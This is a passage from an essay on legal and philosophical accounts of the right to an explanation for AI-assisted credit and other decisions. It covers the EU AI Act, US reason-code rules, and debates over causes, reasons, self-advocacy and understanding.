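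Article 86 applies even if the decision is not fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. The explanation must also cover more than the model. If a refusal came from a blacklist or a loan officer's own judgment, a SHAP explanation of the score would leave out a main element of the decision. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for someone in CK's position, the GDPR would come first.

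The postponement doesn't seem to affect Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates, which for Article 86 was August 2, 2026. For the next year or so, a bank may therefore have to explain the role of a system whose provider does not yet have to make it interpretable. A court would have to settle whether banks owe explanations before the rules for high-risk systems apply in full. A bank might argue that it doesn't, but Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, which is an argument that it does.

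No court has yet ruled on what "main elements" means in practice. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards partly to fill this gap, and argue that the cards could help providers comply with the Act. Article 86 doesn't mention the conditions that an explanation card would state, so a bank might comply by telling the refused applicant that the main elements of its decision were "an existing card and an existing loan".

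### Reason codes in the United States

American law is older and more specific about what a refusal must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Congress introduced this duty in the 1970s partly to expose discrimination, and partly so that applicants could learn where their credit was weak and correct a lender's mistakes. The law was therefore meant to support both recourse and contesting long before AI researchers studied either.

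The reasons a lender gives must be factors that the scoring system actually used, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Stating only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In practice, lenders use reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of employment" that correspond to features or groups of features.

For a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each feature and adds them up, choosing the codes is simple:

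1. Compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average points of a comparison group.
2. Rank the features by how far she fell short.
3. Report the largest shortfalls, usually no more than four, in the standard phrases.

Regulation B's official commentary accepts either of two comparison groups: all applicants, or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It also accepts other methods that give similar results.

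In a model with interactions, no feature has points of its own. A lender can instead use SHAP values, giving the features with the most negative values as the reasons and using the reference population as the comparison group. For the refused applicant, who has both a card and a loan, the choice of comparison group completely changes the notice.

| Comparison group | SHAP value of the card | SHAP value of the loan | Reasons in the notice |
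|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | +0.05 | None |
| Applicants just above the pass mark (those with only a card) | 0 | −0.10 | The loan |
| All approved applicants | −0.10 | −0.05 | The card, then the loan |

The first row is empty because the average applicant, at 0.55, would also have been refused, and this applicant scored slightly better. The lender still owes her a reason, so it would have to use another method. The second and third rows list different principal reasons for the same refusal by the same model. Both are specific and name factors that the system scored. Bordt and colleagues' warning that a provider can choose its explanation therefore applies here too, although the commentary narrows the choice somewhat.

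The choice also matters to the woman whose record lists a loan she doesn't have. A notice that names the loan would alert her to the error, but if the lender had compared her only with approved applicants who have a loan and no card, the notice would have named only the card.

An applicant learns little about what to do next, even from a well-chosen code. The commentary allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against her. A lender that lists "length of residence" doesn't have to tell her that hers was too short, or how many more years she would need. A separate rule may help her more. When a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. She can then ask that company for her file and dispute the false loan. But according to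 PYMNTS, an applicant's rights can depend on how the lender obtained a record such as her rental history.

### What became of the bureau's guidance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau twice told lenders how these duties apply to AI. In a 2022 circular, quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2022), it said that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". A second circular, from 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) reports that ticking a box was enough only if it gave the specific, principal reason. The bureau was concerned about models that use data people would not expect to find in a credit application, because the checklist might have no suitable box for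 reasons based on such data.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. It added that nobody was entitled to rely on nonbinding guidance, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It also used the notice to withdraw its 2021 warning about name-only matching, the mistake behind the false loan.

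The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have a plain statement from the regulator that this holds for machine learning too, and they have less reason to expect the bureau to check. Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau issued a new circular with much the same message in May 2026. This is doubtful, because Liput's description closely resembles the 2022 circular and the new one does not appear in the CFPB's *Recent updates*, although that list may not include circulars.

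The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to Winthrop's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B*, the changes took effect on July 21 and removed the provisions on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group. The rule did not address the duty to give reasons, but the reasons are now less useful to some applicants. If an applicant learns that a lender refused her because of her rental history, and she can show that this factor mainly excludes people of her ethnic origin, she now has a weaker basis for a complaint.

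Critics say other regulators have not filled the gap. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets objected that a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, does not address the risk that models reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably add more than the guarantee, because the law already requires banks to give reasons, but hardly anyone outside a bank can tell whether the reasons in its notices are the real ones.

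### A cause is not yet a justification

Some duties to give reasons require more than an explanation of which factors affected a score. When a public authority refuses a visa or a benefit, it normally has to name the legal rule it applied and the facts that, in its view, meet or fail the rule's conditions. The applicant can then dispute the facts or argue that the authority misread the rule.

Explanation methods identify what influenced a model's output, which is different from giving a legal reason for a decision. Suppose a model scores benefit claims for risk of fraud, and a feature attribution correctly reports that the claimant's postal code contributed most to her score. The authority would still need evidence that she broke a rule before it could lawfully stop her payments. A caseworker might then find an irregularity in her file and cite that, which could be a good legal reason even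 though the caseworker would never have opened the file without the score.

A person who wants to challenge such a decision needs the legal reason to know which allegation to answer, and the attribution to learn that she was singled out because of her postal code. Article 86 comes closest to requiring both, because it covers the AI system's role as well as the main elements of the decision.

### Abilities the laws leave out

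| Rule | Who must be enabled | To do what | What the rule does not secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3) | The subject of a fully automated decision | Express her view and contest the decision | Testing the model herself |
| AI Act, Article 13(1) | The deployer, such as a bank | Interpret outputs and use them appropriately | Any information for the decision subject |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The subject of a decision based on a listed high-risk system | Understand the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as a basis for using her rights | Knowing what would change the decision |
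| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refused credit applicant | Learn the principal reasons | Knowing in which direction, or how far, a factor would have to change |

The European rules mainly help people contest decisions made about them, and give much less protection to recourse. A company that follows the Court of Justice's suggestion may tell an applicant about a change that would have led to approval, but none of these laws requires it to keep the offer open while she makes the change, or to warn her that a second change would undo the first. Recourse was one of the original purposes of American law, but a lender can comply by giving a list of factors from which nobody could make a plan.

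All four rules also leave the choice of explanation largely to the organization that made the decision or built the system. The 50 test queries that Stewart proposes would be a new right in both Europe and the United States. Without a right like this, discrimination is especially hard to detect, because it usually becomes apparent only when one compares people. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that opaque decisions make it hard for people to tell whether they were treated worse because of, for example, their racial origin. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores might have let CK make such a comparison, but under the Court's ruling she may never see it.

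## What do the competing accounts say an adequate explanation must do?

The Court of Justice worked out what "meaningful information" means by asking what people need the information for. Philosophers and social scientists who study explanation mostly do the same, but they start from different purposes and so reach different conclusions. Suppose the refused applicant does have both a card and another open loan, and scored 0.60 when she needed 0.65. The explanation her lender owes her depends on which account is right, and some philosophers think the lender owes her none.

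### The factors that made the difference

An explanation must obviously report what really caused the decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes such causes as difference makers, factors without which the event would not have happened. A thrown rock helps explain a broken window because the window would not have broken without it.

The best argument for this requirement is that most other uses of an explanation depend on it. A person who learns the wrong cause will change or complain about the wrong thing. Knowing the true cause can help even people who can't change it. Taylor mentions someone whose health insurer rejects a request because of an existing illness. That person can't get rid of the illness, but can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system.

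On this account, the lender would tell the applicant that it refused her because she had both a card and a loan, and that it would have approved her with only one of them. This is true, but the lender would also have approved her if it had set its threshold at 0.60, which it may prefer not to mention. Truth alone doesn't determine which difference makers to report, so Taylor adds that an explanation must suit its context. If someone steals a car, an engineer may want to know how the window broke, while a friend wants to know why the thief did it.

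Taylor doubts that opaque systems can supply everything people want from an explanation, especially information about reasons, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. This doubt is less convincing when it concerns only causes, because anyone who can query the lender's model can find a factor that made a difference to its decision without understanding how the model works.

### Why this and not that

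Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, looks for guidance in how people explain things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. They rarely expect a complete list of causes and are content with one or two. They find statistics unsatisfying unless the explanation also gives the underlying cause. They treat explaining as part of a conversation, in which the speaker considers what the listener already seems to believe.

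A lender who followed this advice would first find out what the applicant was comparing her refusal with. The explanation is her card if she is thinking of a neighbor who was approved with only a loan, and her loan if she is thinking of a friend who was approved with only a card. If she expected approval because she has always paid on time, the lender should tell her that its model doesn't consider payment history. The lender can't answer any of these questions with SHAP values, because they compare her score with the average.

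Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, build a definition of explainability on a similar idea. A decision is explainable to an audience to the extent that somebody can give that audience information from which it can draw the inferences it needs for a given purpose. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he wishes Jill were there, because she understands it well enough to repair it. To evaluate any claim that a system is explainable, one should therefore ask:

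1. Who is the audience, and what is the purpose?
2. Which inferences does the audience need to draw?
3. What information would enable it to draw them?
4. Who will provide this information?

Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that introduced a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors there wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same in any case. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explainable AI lacks a well-defined goal until researchers say what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision. Both positions are close to the abilities-based account of understanding.

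Nyrup and Robinson's definition lets anyone choose a convenient purpose. A bank, for example, could call its model explainable because its explanations reduce complaints. The definition takes the relevant purpose from the conversation in which someone makes the claim, and the recipient's own wishes count only if that conversation is about them. Nyrup and Robinson can reply that their framework brings such disagreements into the open, since a regulator can object to the bank's purpose once the bank has to name it. This is a good defense of the definition, but deciding which purposes a lender has a duty to serve still requires a moral or political argument.

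### Reasons that someone can answer for

One such argument starts from the need to hold somebody responsible. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason, which *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates with an example. John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood, and he donates blood because the donation service will test it. His wish to be tested is his *motivating reason*, the one that moved him to act. A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favor of an action. John's wish doesn't justify donating, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other people at risk.

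Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a human resources manager who rejects an applicant because she is a Black woman. She can blame the manager and take legal action. If a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reason, and nobody could have foreseen it, there may be no one to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues want to close it partly because people who can be blamed take more care, and partly as a matter of justice.

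Their solution is usually to have a person make the final decision. But people are responsible only for what they were in a position to know. If Herbert approves a ranking but can't tell what it is based on, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. He therefore needs the system's recommendation explained, and Baum and colleagues think the explanation should consist of reasons.

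Reasons are most useful when the person and the system disagree. Each may have information that the other lacks, and a recommendation that seems sensible given only the system's information may be terrible once someone combines the two. Suppose the loan officer knows that the applicant has one payment left on an existing loan. He can't tell from a score of 0.60 alone whether this matters. If he learns that the score is low because she has two open commitments, he can see that it does.

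On this account, a named officer would tell the applicant something like "I refused you because I think someone with two credit commitments will struggle with a third." She could then ask whether he had considered that one of those commitments was about to end, and he would have to answer.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects that explanation methods cannot deliver what Baum and colleagues ask for. Graff considers two kinds of views about what it means to explain an action by someone's reasons. On the first, the explanation cites inner states that moved the person, including an attitude that something counts in favor of the action, and it is unclear how any state of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. On the second, the explanation shows the action in a positive light from the person's point of view, which makes sense only for someone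 with recognizable beliefs and concerns who could go on to say why the action seemed right. Graff concludes that these methods' output is better described as a causal explanation, and that calling it a reason could lead people to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

Graff seems to be right about the methods. A SHAP value of −0.10 for a credit card measures the card's influence on a number and doesn't reflect any belief about credit cards. The argument about responsibility can still hold, because the loan officer doesn't need the model to have reasons. He needs facts that he can weigh and adopt as his own reasons. The model can show him that two commitments lower the score, but he has to know why they should count against a borrower. If he doesn't, he can't give the applicant a reason, and signing the refusal does little to supply one.

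### Speaking up for oneself

To improve its schools, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating teachers in 2009, and the results influenced which teachers lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022) reports in *The Right to Explanation* that the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why the city had fired them. She compares them with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without ever learning the charge. He can't contest the verdict, and he couldn't have avoided it by following the rules, because he didn't know them.

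According to Vredenburgh, he lacked informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, to adjust one's behavior to the rules in pursuit of one's goals, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. People need these abilities most in hierarchical institutions they can't avoid, or that distribute goods they can't reasonably do without.

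Vredenburgh accepts that a duty to explain is a burden, so she argues that it protects an important interest, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. The duty covers two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, and mainly helps people who want to influence the rule or challenge its application. A causal explanation gives the rule and what generally causes the outcome it rewards, such as repaying a loan, and mainly helps people plan what to do. Neither kind describes how a model calculated a particular person's score.

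The lender could therefore tell the refused applicant that it approves people who have exactly one existing credit commitment, because one shows that another company has trusted them and two suggest financial strain. The rule covers all four rows of the lender's table, and knowing it would stop her from giving up both the card and the loan. She could also dispute the reason by asking what evidence the lender has that people with two commitments are under strain. If it had none, she would have good grounds for a complaint.

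Vredenburgh argues that people need more than evidence of unfair treatment, and gives the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Behm had evidence, because a friend told him that he had received the lowest result on a personality test. But it was his father, a retired lawyer, who filed a discrimination complaint, and most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to object if she doesn't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness.

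The most serious objection Vredenburgh considers is that an explanation simple enough for most people to follow may leave out what matters, while one tailored to each person would be too expensive. She proposes combining a general description of the rules with free expert help, such as that of a welfare caseworker. She points to an Australian system that looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it wrongly demanded money from many seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicized this method, people could correct their own cases without learning how the system had processed each one.

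The Australian method was simple, however. Vredenburgh assumes that researchers can extract comparable rules from complex models with little effort, and the results on LIME and SHAP give little support for that. If a system can't be described by such rules, she is prepared to rule it out for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to, unless the people affected have a chance to learn how to meet its criteria.

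Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026) that explanations that serve self-advocacy often reduce accuracy too much. Such explanations must be true, and people must be able to check them. Some decisions are open-ended, meaning that the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and can't fix them in advance. Judging which new business will succeed might be an example. They argue that providing true and checkable explanations of open-ended decisions makes those decisions less accurate, whether a person or an AI system decides. Self-advocacy therefore can't support a general right to explanation by itself, although legality, fairness or trust may justify a thorough explanation in particular settings.

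Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a right to an explanation in most of its forms because they think an explanation would usually be superfluous, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to secure what people need than some alternative. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. How rare they are is hard to know, because where people get no explanation, many of the mistakes an explanation would have exposed will never be counted.

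### Power in public

Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the person the decision is about. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people with power also owe explanations to their political community. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. AI can concentrate this power. For example, courts in many parts of the United States use a tool called COMPAS when deciding whom to detain before trial. According to Lazar, the head of the company that makes COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

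Lazar thinks that even when powerful people have good aims, their power is in tension with liberty, equality and collective self-government unless they have the authority to exercise it and follow proper procedures. When they use it to govern, Lazar adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the community be able to determine for themselves that these conditions hold. Community members can do this only if the powerful explain how they make decisions.

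A lender that governed in this sense would have to explain to the public who chose the threshold, what information the model uses and who can overrule it. Anyone could read this explanation, including people who had never applied for a loan, but it might not tell a refused applicant anything about her own case.

It isn't clear that a lender governs in Lazar's sense. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions, and his examples are government agencies and social media companies. A small lender with many competitors has little power of this kind, much less than a credit agency whose scores most lenders use.

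Another objection is that the public may be able to judge a system without an explanation of how it reaches its decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses proposals to publish a system's goals, performance and biases, and how well its human oversight and complaint procedures work. This would give people a basis for opposing the system as a whole. Buijsman replies that they would still find it difficult to challenge individual decisions, and that a system that is acceptable overall can be wrong about someone. But individual decisions are more Vredenburgh's concern than Lazar's. Good records of a scoring system's purpose and performance might well be enough for the public to judge whether it is legitimate.

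### When a good record might be enough

Some philosophers, whose arguments Buijsman reviews, go further and deny that a reliable system needs to be explainable at all. London points out that doctors often use treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital prefers an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will undergo unnecessary tests. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting an AI system's recommended dose of chemotherapy because a reliable process produced it. By their standard, a system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it did well on a test, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan argues that developers can detect discriminatory bias in the pattern of a system's outputs and correct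 it without explaining the model.

A lender persuaded by these arguments would tell the refused applicant that her score was too low, how accurately its model predicts repayment, and who has tested the model. She would not learn that her credit commitments contributed to the refusal.

Babic and colleagues agree that explanation is unnecessary, but would replace it with a justification. People trust the painkiller acetaminophen because of clinical trials and regulators, although nobody fully understands how it works. Understanding also doesn't guarantee trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donated kidneys that reduces a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. People who learned of this rule would trust the system less.

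Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal a system's motivating reasons but can't. A justification requires only normative reasons, which people can supply through moral argument. They compare this with an American appeals court, which checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to find out what moved the judge. If a patient asks why he is low in the queue for a kidney, the people responsible should defend how they allocate kidneys. They might cite patients' need and chances of survival, and show that race plays no part.

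The refused applicant would then hear why the lender thinks it acceptable to refuse people with scores below 0.65, and how its refusals are distributed across groups. *When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) supports the same shift in emphasis, arguing that the explanations XAI methods offer never overlap with the ethically useful ones. That claim seems too strong, because a counterfactual showing that the lender would have approved a man with the same record would be ethically useful to almost anyone who received it.

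That example also creates a problem for Babic and colleagues. Suppose a loan officer turns the applicant away because she is a woman, and then cites her two credit commitments. The commitments might justify refusing the loan, but they were not the reason for this refusal. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeals court would want to know if a judge had taken a bribe, but treat this as an extreme exception. They could reply that an unfair pattern would show up across many decisions. Checking for such a pattern would catch a consistently biased policy, but would probably miss a single biased decision.

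### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman challenges the argument from reliability. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so better AI outputs improve decisions only if that person uses them well. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from a system that was 86% accurate. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people working alone, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

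People also need explanations to correct mistakes afterward. Someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was, and developers need to know what went wrong so they can prevent it from happening again. Developers can sometimes guess the cause from the outputs. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the resemblance was obvious, but many errors are harder to diagnose.

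Buijsman acknowledges that current explanation methods hardly improve people's decisions either, which is the weak point in his case. He thinks this is because the methods fail to give people understanding, not because understanding is useless. That is plausible, since participants in studies of these methods also do no better at predicting what the system will do. But much of his argument then rests on explanations that nobody can yet provide for complex models. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes does not count against an opaque system that leads to better final decisions.

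He proposes giving AI systems roles in which their outputs need no explanation. A health insurer, for example, can let a system pay the claims it scores highly and have employees examine the rest without its help. Whenever a claim is rejected, an employee made that decision and can give the reasons. The lender could likewise approve high scorers automatically and send the refused applicant's file to a loan officer who does not see her score.

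Canada's visa system already divides the work in much this way, yet its refusal letters left applicants unsure why they were refused. The arrangement ensures that someone has reasons for the decision, but not that anyone tells the applicant what they are. It also gives up the model's help with difficult cases, which is a loss if the model judges them better than the officer does.

### Do people meet the same standard?

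London also complains of a double standard, since people are often bad at explaining their own decisions and it seems unfair to expect more of machines. Babic and colleagues similarly compare the human mind to a black box and point out that a judge may not know what really led to a ruling. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that supporters of a right to explanation have no good grounds for demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable ones in social and scientific policy. By contrast, Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh want automated systems to be more transparent than people have to be.

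The charge doesn't affect Vredenburgh's account, because she applies the right to explanation to any institution whose fairness depends on self-advocacy, including a bureaucracy that uses no computers. She would require the same explanation whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

Others deny that people and machines are equally opaque. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* defends this position, and its title suggests what may be the best argument for it, that giving a reason can regulate what a person does afterward. A loan officer who tells one applicant that two commitments are too many is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, and his colleagues can hold him to it. A SHAP value puts no such pressure on a model. The officer's stated reason can therefore become a good guide to his later decisions even if it is a poor guide to why he made the first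 one.

This difference shouldn't be exaggerated. A model that gives the same score to the same inputs is more consistent than many loan officers, whatever reasons they give. The company that runs the model can also make commitments, such as promising to approve anyone who meets the conditions on an explanation card. The stronger reason for treating AI differently may be its reach. A loan officer's odd opinion about credit cards affects only the applicants he sees, while the same quirk in a widely used model affects everyone it scores.

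### Making sense of what happened

An applicant who doesn't plan to reapply, complain or campaign may still be troubled by a refusal. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use "hermeneutic harm" to mean the emotional and psychological pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of something that has happened. People have expectations about how the world works and how others will treat them. When an event conflicts with these expectations, they try to reinterpret the event or revise the expectations, and they suffer if they can do neither.

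In one of their examples, a small business owner applies for a loan with excellent financial reports and letters of commitment from suppliers. The bank's AI system rejects her, and the bank sends her an "AI Decision Report", a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. At a meeting, the bank's technical staff list many of the features the model used and some of their weightings, but can't tell her how any particular part of her application affected the result. Even if nothing went wrong with the system, this hurts her, because she did what a good applicant should do and still doesn't know why it wasn't enough.

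To help the refused applicant make sense of her case, the lender would have to address what she expected. She may have thought that two companies' willingness to give her credit would count in her favor. The lender could tell her that many people would think so, and that its model favors applicants with one credit commitment but not those with two.

But a false story might comfort her just as well. Rebera and colleagues accept that truth is of secondary importance for making sense of an event, and that even calling it bad luck can help. They note that a wildly untrue account is more likely to clash with her other beliefs or with those of people around her. But a lender could invent a plausible story that avoids such clashes, and it might persuade her to accept a refusal she should have challenged. The need to make sense of a decision is therefore a good reason to present a true explanation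 in a form she can understand, but not to give her anything less.

### Which disagreements are real?

Some of these accounts seem to compete only because they concern different people. A loan officer needs facts to weigh, an applicant needs to know the rule and the reasons for it, and the public needs to know who made the rule and by what authority. A lender can owe something to all of them. Lazar describes his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's, and Nyrup and Robinson's definition covers both if the audience and purpose are specified differently for each. Baum and colleagues and Graff also disagree less if the reasons for a decision only have to be those of the person who makes it.

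Other disagreements remain even when everyone has the same applicant and the same question in mind. One is whether a lender with an accurate and generally fair model owes her anything about her own case. As Buijsman presents them, London and Krishnan think what matters is that decisions turn out well. Vredenburgh thinks people should also be able to speak up for themselves and correct mistakes, and Buijsman agrees that this would matter even if the outcomes were the same. Better evidence about accuracy couldn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides value different things.

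The accounts also disagree about whether the lender must reveal what actually led to the refusal or may offer any good reason for it. American credit law and the Court of Justice both require disclosure of the real basis of the decision. The example of the biased loan officer suggests that they are right, at least where discrimination is a serious possibility.

A third dispute is partly about a factual question, whether explainable systems are less accurate. London's argument has force only if they are, and Cordasco and Véliz think that explanation does reduce accuracy in open-ended decisions. Buijsman, however, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. If a lender can predict repayment equally well with a model that people can read, accuracy is no excuse for refusing to explain. But for images, free text and other data with many dimensions,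 there may be no readable model that is as good. Babic and colleagues make this point, and although they have doubts about explanations produced after the fact, they favor linear models and decision trees for critical decisions where these work well.

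## What does it mean to explain a system so that a person can go on with it?

Most of these accounts begin with what a lender has to disclose, such as causes, reasons or a record of accuracy. Speith and colleagues begin instead with what a person can do once she has the explanation. Their abilities-based account resembles Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), of what it takes to understand a rule well enough to carry on alone.

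### "Now I can go on"

Wittgenstein imagines one person writing the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another tries to find the pattern. After 29, the second person exclaims, "Now I can go on!" He might have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognized the series, or just written 41 with a feeling that it was easy.

His understanding doesn't consist in any of these experiences. The formula could occur to someone who doesn't know how to use it, and people can continue a series correctly without thinking of a formula. Wittgenstein compares understanding to mastering a technique. He treats "Now I can go on" as a signal, and other people judge whether the speaker used it rightly by what he does next. Similarly, asking a refused applicant what the lender would decide about somebody else is a better test of whether she understands the decision than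 her feeling that she does.

An explanation doesn't have to be complete to pass this test. Someone could always ask what the words in an explanation mean, and then ask the same about the answer. Wittgenstein says an explanation serves "to remove or to avert a misunderstanding" that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding one can imagine. A signpost is in order if it does its job under normal circumstances. The refused applicant, who has a card and another loan, would probably assume that giving up both could only help. The lender can avert the misunderstanding most likely to hurt her by warning her against this, whereas sending her SHAP values of 0 and +0.05 would probably cause a new one.

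A map has to contain less than the territory to help anyone. Demichelis (2024) makes this point in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire it depicts and later generations find it useless.

Teaching by example can also go wrong. In *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020), Ginsborg recounts the case of a pupil who has learned to write series such as 0, 2, 4, 6 and has shown that he can do it for numbers up to 1,000. When his teacher tells him to keep adding 2 past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, but the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Everything he saw in his lessons fits the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", so showing him the same examples again won't help, and he could misread a further instruction too.

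Wittgenstein's answer is shared practice. A person can follow a signpost only where people have a custom of using signposts. Thinking that one is following a rule is not the same as following it, so the pupil's own sense that he is going on in the same way can't make 1,004 correct. According to the summary in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), people learn to go on in the same way through examples, correction, habit and shared practices.

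### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues sort the abilities involved in understanding an AI system into six groups, which they illustrate with the case of April, the rejected job applicant.

| Ability | What the person can do | Example from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what a piece of information refers to | The hiring manager sees that the system ranked April tenth |
| Assessing | Judge when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate or too risky | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate |
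| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do with a given input | A consultant who knows the system expects it to favor April and encourages her to apply |
| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | April adds information that she knows to be influential |
| Explaining | State causes of an output, or how the system's parts work together | Someone points out that April's education affected her rank |
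| Designing | Specify parts that together would meet the requirements | A developer constructs features that support fair and accurate rankings |

Training a neural network doesn't count as designing, because a developer can do it without being able to specify how the finished network works.

The abilities toward the bottom of the table tend to be harder to acquire, but the order isn't strict. Someone might be able to explain how a medical score came about but lack the medical knowledge to assess it. Speith and colleagues want an explanation to provide whichever ability serves the person's aim, which isn't always a harder one. A manager who only has to read a ranking, for example, doesn't need to know how to build one.

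The account's main attraction is that researchers can test abilities. They can't rely on people's own reports of what they understand, because psychologists have found that people systematically overrate their understanding of everyday objects. They also have to rule out lucky guessing and mere repetition of the explanation. Speith and colleagues suggest asking participants to put the explanation in their own words or to make predictions about a range of hypothetical cases. The range matters because guessing is more likely to succeed when there are few cases. The refused applicant's lender has only three other types of applicant, so one person in eight would get all three decisions right by tossing a coin.

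Krishnan objects that such abilities result from understanding but are not what understanding consists in. A person might understand a system perfectly and lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues accept that their account may not capture everything about understanding, since they want a useful concept for AI research rather than a definition of understanding. Krishnan, who thinks that developers can correct bias without explaining a model, would rather drop the concept and work directly on aims such as fairness. But someone still has to find out whether a system is fair, and it helps to say what that person must be able to do.

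### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl et al., 2023) distinguishes *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. Native speakers of English know when to say "I am reading" instead of "I read", but many couldn't explain the choice. Conversely, someone might know all about fibers and spinning wheels without knowing how fast to draw out the wool.

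Buschmeier and colleagues consider extreme cases of this kind rare, because comprehension and enabledness usually support each other. Comprehension also becomes visible only when a person uses it, even if just to answer a question. They think people need a good deal of both to have agency, the ability to control and adapt their digital environment. A person who has learned a procedure by heart is stuck when the situation changes.

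An applicant who has learned only "cancel the card" can't tell that this advice no longer applies once she has repaid her loan. If she knows that the lender wants exactly one credit commitment, she can see for herself that she should now keep the card. She needs this fact about the rule because her circumstances will change in ways that nobody listed for her.

### Is it enough to track what a system does?

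Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that in many cases people can judge whether a system's decision was justified without an explanation of its inner workings. In those cases, Zerilli considers an explanation sufficient if it lets people predict the system's behavior and accounts for that behavior the way people usually explain one another's actions, as the result of beliefs and goals.

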